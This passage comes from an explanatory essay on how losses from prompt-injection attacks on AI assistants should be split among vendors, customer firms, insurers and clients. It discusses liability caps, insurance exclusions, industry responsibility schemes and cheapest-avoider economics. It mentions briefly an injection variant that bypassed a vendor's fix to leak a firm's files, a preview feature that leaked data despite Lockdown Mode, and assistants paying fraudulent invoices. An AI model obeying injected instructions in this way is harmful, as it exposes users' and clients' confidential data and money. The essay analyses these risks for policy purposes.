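| OpenAI, breach of its security or confidentiality duties | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| OpenAI, gross negligence | £200,000 | £2 million |

If OpenAI breaches its security duties, the firm can claim for lost business, which the other two vendors exclude, but the cap stays the same. The firm could recover at most 6% of the larger loss unless it can prove gross negligence. A vendor that had patched the reported attack path within weeks would probably not count as grossly negligent.

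The cap is also lowest for new customers. If the leak happened three months into a contract with monthly payments, the firm would have paid only £30,000. A trial with twenty employees would cost £4,800 a year, even though one of them might well be a partner with access to every client's file.

These amounts assume that the firm wins. If it had a 30% chance of proving a breach that entitled it to £90,000, the claim would be worth £27,000 before legal costs. The firm would also have to go to arbitration, which for an Irish customer of Anthropic means a single arbitrator in Dublin. The firm's clients have not signed any of these contracts, so the cap does not limit what they can claim from the vendor.

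Caps of this type are common in software contracts, and they are defensible. A vendor that charges £20 a month cannot insure every customer against losses it has no way to estimate. If it had to, a firm that used the assistant only to write brochures would pay more to cover one that used it on tax files.

### Insurance

The firm might instead insure itself. A cyber policy normally pays for investigating a breach, notifying clients and defending claims, but many policies apply only if someone gained unauthorised access to the insured's systems. In the February leak, nobody stole a password and the assistant used permissions the firm had given it, so an insurer could argue that the access was authorised. The firm should have the stronger case, because the attacker clearly had no right to the files, but it would rather settle the question before a breach. Coalition, a cyber insurer, introduced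 wording in 2024 that expressly covers security failures caused by AI.

Insurance policies that cover payment fraud often set a lower maximum payout for it than for other losses, and they commonly require that the criminal deceived an employee. If an assistant paid a false invoice without asking anyone, the criminal deceived a model instead, and the policy may not cover the loss. A firm should ask its insurer whether such losses are covered before it lets an assistant make payments.

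Some insurers are moving to exclude AI from other policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These often change little for a data leak, because many general liability policies already excluded the disclosure of confidential data. An exclusion in an accountant's professional liability policy would matter more, because that policy would normally cover a claim from a client who relied on a wrong filing date. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a very broad AI exclusion for such policies. These wordings are American, so an Irish firm would need to check its own policies.

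Insurers have reason to be cautious regardless of how often attacks succeed. They can use many firms' premiums to pay for one firm's breach as long as breaches happen separately. But an injection that works on one copy of an assistant may work on thousands, and then every insured customer could claim in the same week.

### How the industry divides the work

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI model developers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and divides the tasks as follows.

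| Role | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Developers of the model | Anticipate uses, assess risks, help others build safeguards, keep working on defences against injection |
| Deployers, who serve the agent to users | Isolate the agent, limit its privileges, check inputs and outputs, monitor it, keep logs where appropriate |
| Providers of tools and agent software | None listed |
| Third parties, such as shops and websites the agent visits | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
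| Users, who acquire the agent | Decide what to use it for and which permissions to grant |

The accounting firm is a deployer in the ordinary sense, but it counts as at least partly a user under the Forum's scheme because it acquired a finished assistant. The company that sells the assistant may be both developer and deployer. Isolating the agent is then the vendor's task, because the firm cannot rebuild OpenAI's containers. A vendor that cited the Forum's list to assign all the deployer's tasks to its customers would be asking them to do things they cannot do.

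The blank for tool providers also matters because customers often attach other companies' tools to their assistants. OpenAI makes developers of connected apps responsible for the security of their own interfaces, but tells customers that they use such apps at their own risk. If an insecure app leaks the firm's mail, the assistant's vendor may disclaim responsibility, and the app's maker may be too small to pay for the loss.

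ETSI's AI security standard is stricter because it requires developers to supply patches where possible and to warn operators about threats the developers cannot resolve. The Forum mostly describes what each party "can" do, and its list of roles includes no duty to warn customers and no time limit for repairs. The Forum's members would bear much of the burden of such duties. However, the tasks it lists are sensible, and independent agencies recommend most of them.

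Neither scheme determines who pays. A court or an arbitrator could still use either as evidence of what a careful company does. ETSI's would help the firm more, because if the vendor knew it could not close a class of attack and had not told the firm, the firm could cite a published standard that required the vendor to disclose it.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. People who have to bear a loss will spend money on preventing it as long as prevention costs less than the loss. The loss should therefore fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.

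Suppose a flaw causes an expected loss of £1,000 a year at each of 1,000 customers, or £1 million in total. The vendor could fix it for £100,000. Each customer could avoid it by buying extra software for £500, or £500,000 in total. If the vendor bears the loss, it will make the fix, but if the customers bear it, they will buy the software and together spend five times what the fix would have cost.

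The argument fails if the vendor is formally responsible for the loss but pays little of it. Because of liability caps, undetected thefts and claims too small to be worth bringing, it might pay only 5% of the total, or £50,000. It would then save money by leaving the flaw open, unless it feared for its reputation. Concern for reputation probably explains most of the patching described earlier, since the contracts give vendors little financial reason to do it. That concern is a weaker incentive to fix flaws that nobody publishes.

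A deeper objection is that there may be no single cheapest avoider, because the customer cannot inspect or retrain the model and the vendor cannot see which of the customer's files are sensitive. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked instead who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. With an AI assistant, the vendor has the data on how often attacks work and the customer knows what a theft would cost, so neither can make the comparison alone.

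### Knowledge, control and profit

Another argument is that a party that knows of a danger and lets someone else run into it should bear the loss, because it takes away that person's chance to avoid the danger. Between a researcher's report and the fix, the vendor knows of the flaw and the customer usually does not, so the vendor should bear losses in that period.

Vendors can object that a warning would also tip off attackers. That is a good reason to keep the flaw secret, but the vendor could still compensate anyone harmed in the meantime instead of leaving the customer with the loss. A harder objection to answer is that this rule rewards ignorance, because a vendor that never looked for flaws and had no address for reports would know of none. The rule therefore has to cover flaws that a reasonable vendor would have found, and the parties will argue about which flaws those are. The customer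 also knows about some of the risk, because general warnings about prompt injection have been public for years.

The argument from control is that people should answer only for what they could have changed. The Forum similarly thinks guidance should match the layers each party controls. On this view, the vendor answers for the model and its servers, and the customer answers for its own permissions and settings. But a vendor can give customers nominal control by adding a switch. Customers have little real control if the switch disables half the product or if nobody explains what it protects against. The vendor also decides whether the switch is on or off by default.

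Some people think that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does, because otherwise they will take too many risks at other people's expense. This doesn't settle which company should pay, since both profit. The vendor earns £120,000 a year, and the firm presumably saves more than that in staff time or it would not pay. The argument is much stronger for the firm's clients, who may have gained nothing from the assistant and had no say in its use. It supports compensating them first and letting the two companies argue over the loss afterwards.

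### Why full cover for either side is a mistake

If either the vendor or the firm paid for every loss, the other would have little reason to be careful. Economists call this double moral hazard, and splitting the loss by a fixed percentage does not solve it.

In the worked example for the 500-person firm, limiting the assistant to the files each employee needed cut the expected loss from £64,000 a year to £23,500, a saving of £40,500. If keeping those permissions up to date costs £20,000 a year, the precaution is well worth taking. But if the vendor always pays 60% of any loss, the precaution cuts the firm's own share from £25,600 to £9,400, a saving of only £16,200. That is less than the precaution costs, so the firm will leave access unrestricted.

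This changes if the vendor pays 60% only when the firm has limited the agent's access. The firm would then bear the whole £64,000 without the limits, but £29,400 with them (£9,400 in losses plus £20,000 for upkeep), so it takes the precaution. The vendor still has a reason to reduce attacks, because it pays a share of the losses when they succeed against careful customers. But somebody has to establish after a breach whether the permissions were limited, and the vendor would have a strong incentive to find a mailbox that the firm had overlooked.

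### Three losses

The arguments agree on some losses and conflict on others.

| Argument | Variant gets round a fix | Restricted mode left off | Needless mailbox access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest avoider | Vendor | Depends on the work lost | Firm |
| Knowledge | Vendor | Each knows half | Firm, if it can see what it has connected |
| Control | Vendor | Firm | Firm, if it can grant less |
| Profit | Both | Both | Both |

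When a variant bypasses a fix, as in the February leak, the case for holding the vendor liable is strong. The vendor had the report, wrote the patch, and was the only party able to test close variants before release. Its best reply is that a rule aimed at failed fixes would punish companies for trying, and that some would respond by calling more flaws "intended behaviour". To avoid this, the vendor should be liable for a reported weakness whether or not it attempts a repair. It should not be liable, however, for a variant so unlike the original that no reasonable test would have included it.

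A restricted mode such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the hardest case. The firm could have switched it on, but if that took up ten minutes a week for each of 500 employees over 44 working weeks, at £40 an hour, the firm would lose about £147,000 a year to avoid an expected £54,000 of data theft. Leaving the mode off would then be reasonable, and it would be odd to treat that decision as negligence. The answer changes if the firm could limit the mode to the fifty people who handle the most sensitive files. That would cost about £14,700 a year and might prevent half the expected theft, or £27,000.

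The vendor has to share responsibility if its advice was unclear. OpenAI's announcement of Lockdown Mode named a much smaller group of intended users than its help page did. A firm that left the mode off because it relied on the announcement has a fair complaint, but a firm that had read the help page and left the mode off to avoid the trouble has a much weaker one.

When a firm gives an assistant more access than it needs, the loss from an attack can be divided. Suppose an administrator connects the whole client archive when the assistant needs only current files, and an attack then causes a loss of £200,000 instead of £50,000. The firm should bear the extra £150,000, because its own choice caused it and the vendor could not have known which files were unnecessary. The other £50,000 would have been lost anyway, and who should bear it depends on the flaw. If the connector offered only the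 entire archive or nothing, the vendor's design caused the unnecessary access, and the firm's share should be smaller.

### Proposals for dividing the loss

With safe defaults, the vendor would ship an agent with its riskiest abilities turned off, and the customer could turn them on. The EU has adopted a version of this for products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. Safe defaults help small firms most, since they are the least likely to change a setting. They also make later disputes easier to settle, because a customer that turned on a risky feature chose to do so. OpenAI prefers to make such restrictions optional. The Forum supports limiting what agents can do but wants deployers to weigh this against usefulness. Safe defaults don't fix faults like the page preview that let data out even in Lockdown Mode.

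Disclosure has wider support. ETSI requires warnings about unresolved threats, EU law will require manufacturers to publish details of fixed flaws from December 2027, and Microsoft already issues public records for critical cloud flaws. People disagree about how much to publish. Microsoft's records of the Copilot flaws omit the dates and attack traces that the accounting firm needs. Publishing these after a fix would tell attackers little beyond what the researchers had already published, and it would let customers check whether anything had been stolen from them.

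Vendors have shown the least interest in sharing liability for stolen data, although two of them already share it for copyright claims. OpenAI protects business customers if someone claims that ChatGPT's output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. Microsoft attaches a similar condition. In line with the argument that liability should follow control, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires extra precautions only from customers whose AI service has adjustable safety systems, not from those who use a Copilot with fixed ones.

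The same structure could cover prompt injection. The vendor would pay for a leak through its own servers, up to a limit well above a year's fees, if the customer had kept the recommended protections on and restricted the assistant's access. Small customers would gain the most, because they cannot negotiate a better contract. Vendors would object that copyright claims are fairly rare and go through the courts, whereas one successful injection could produce thousands of claims at once. A cap on the total payout for any one attack, with the money shared among the victims, would meet part of that objection. Customers would then know in advance roughly how much of the risk they needed to insure themselves.
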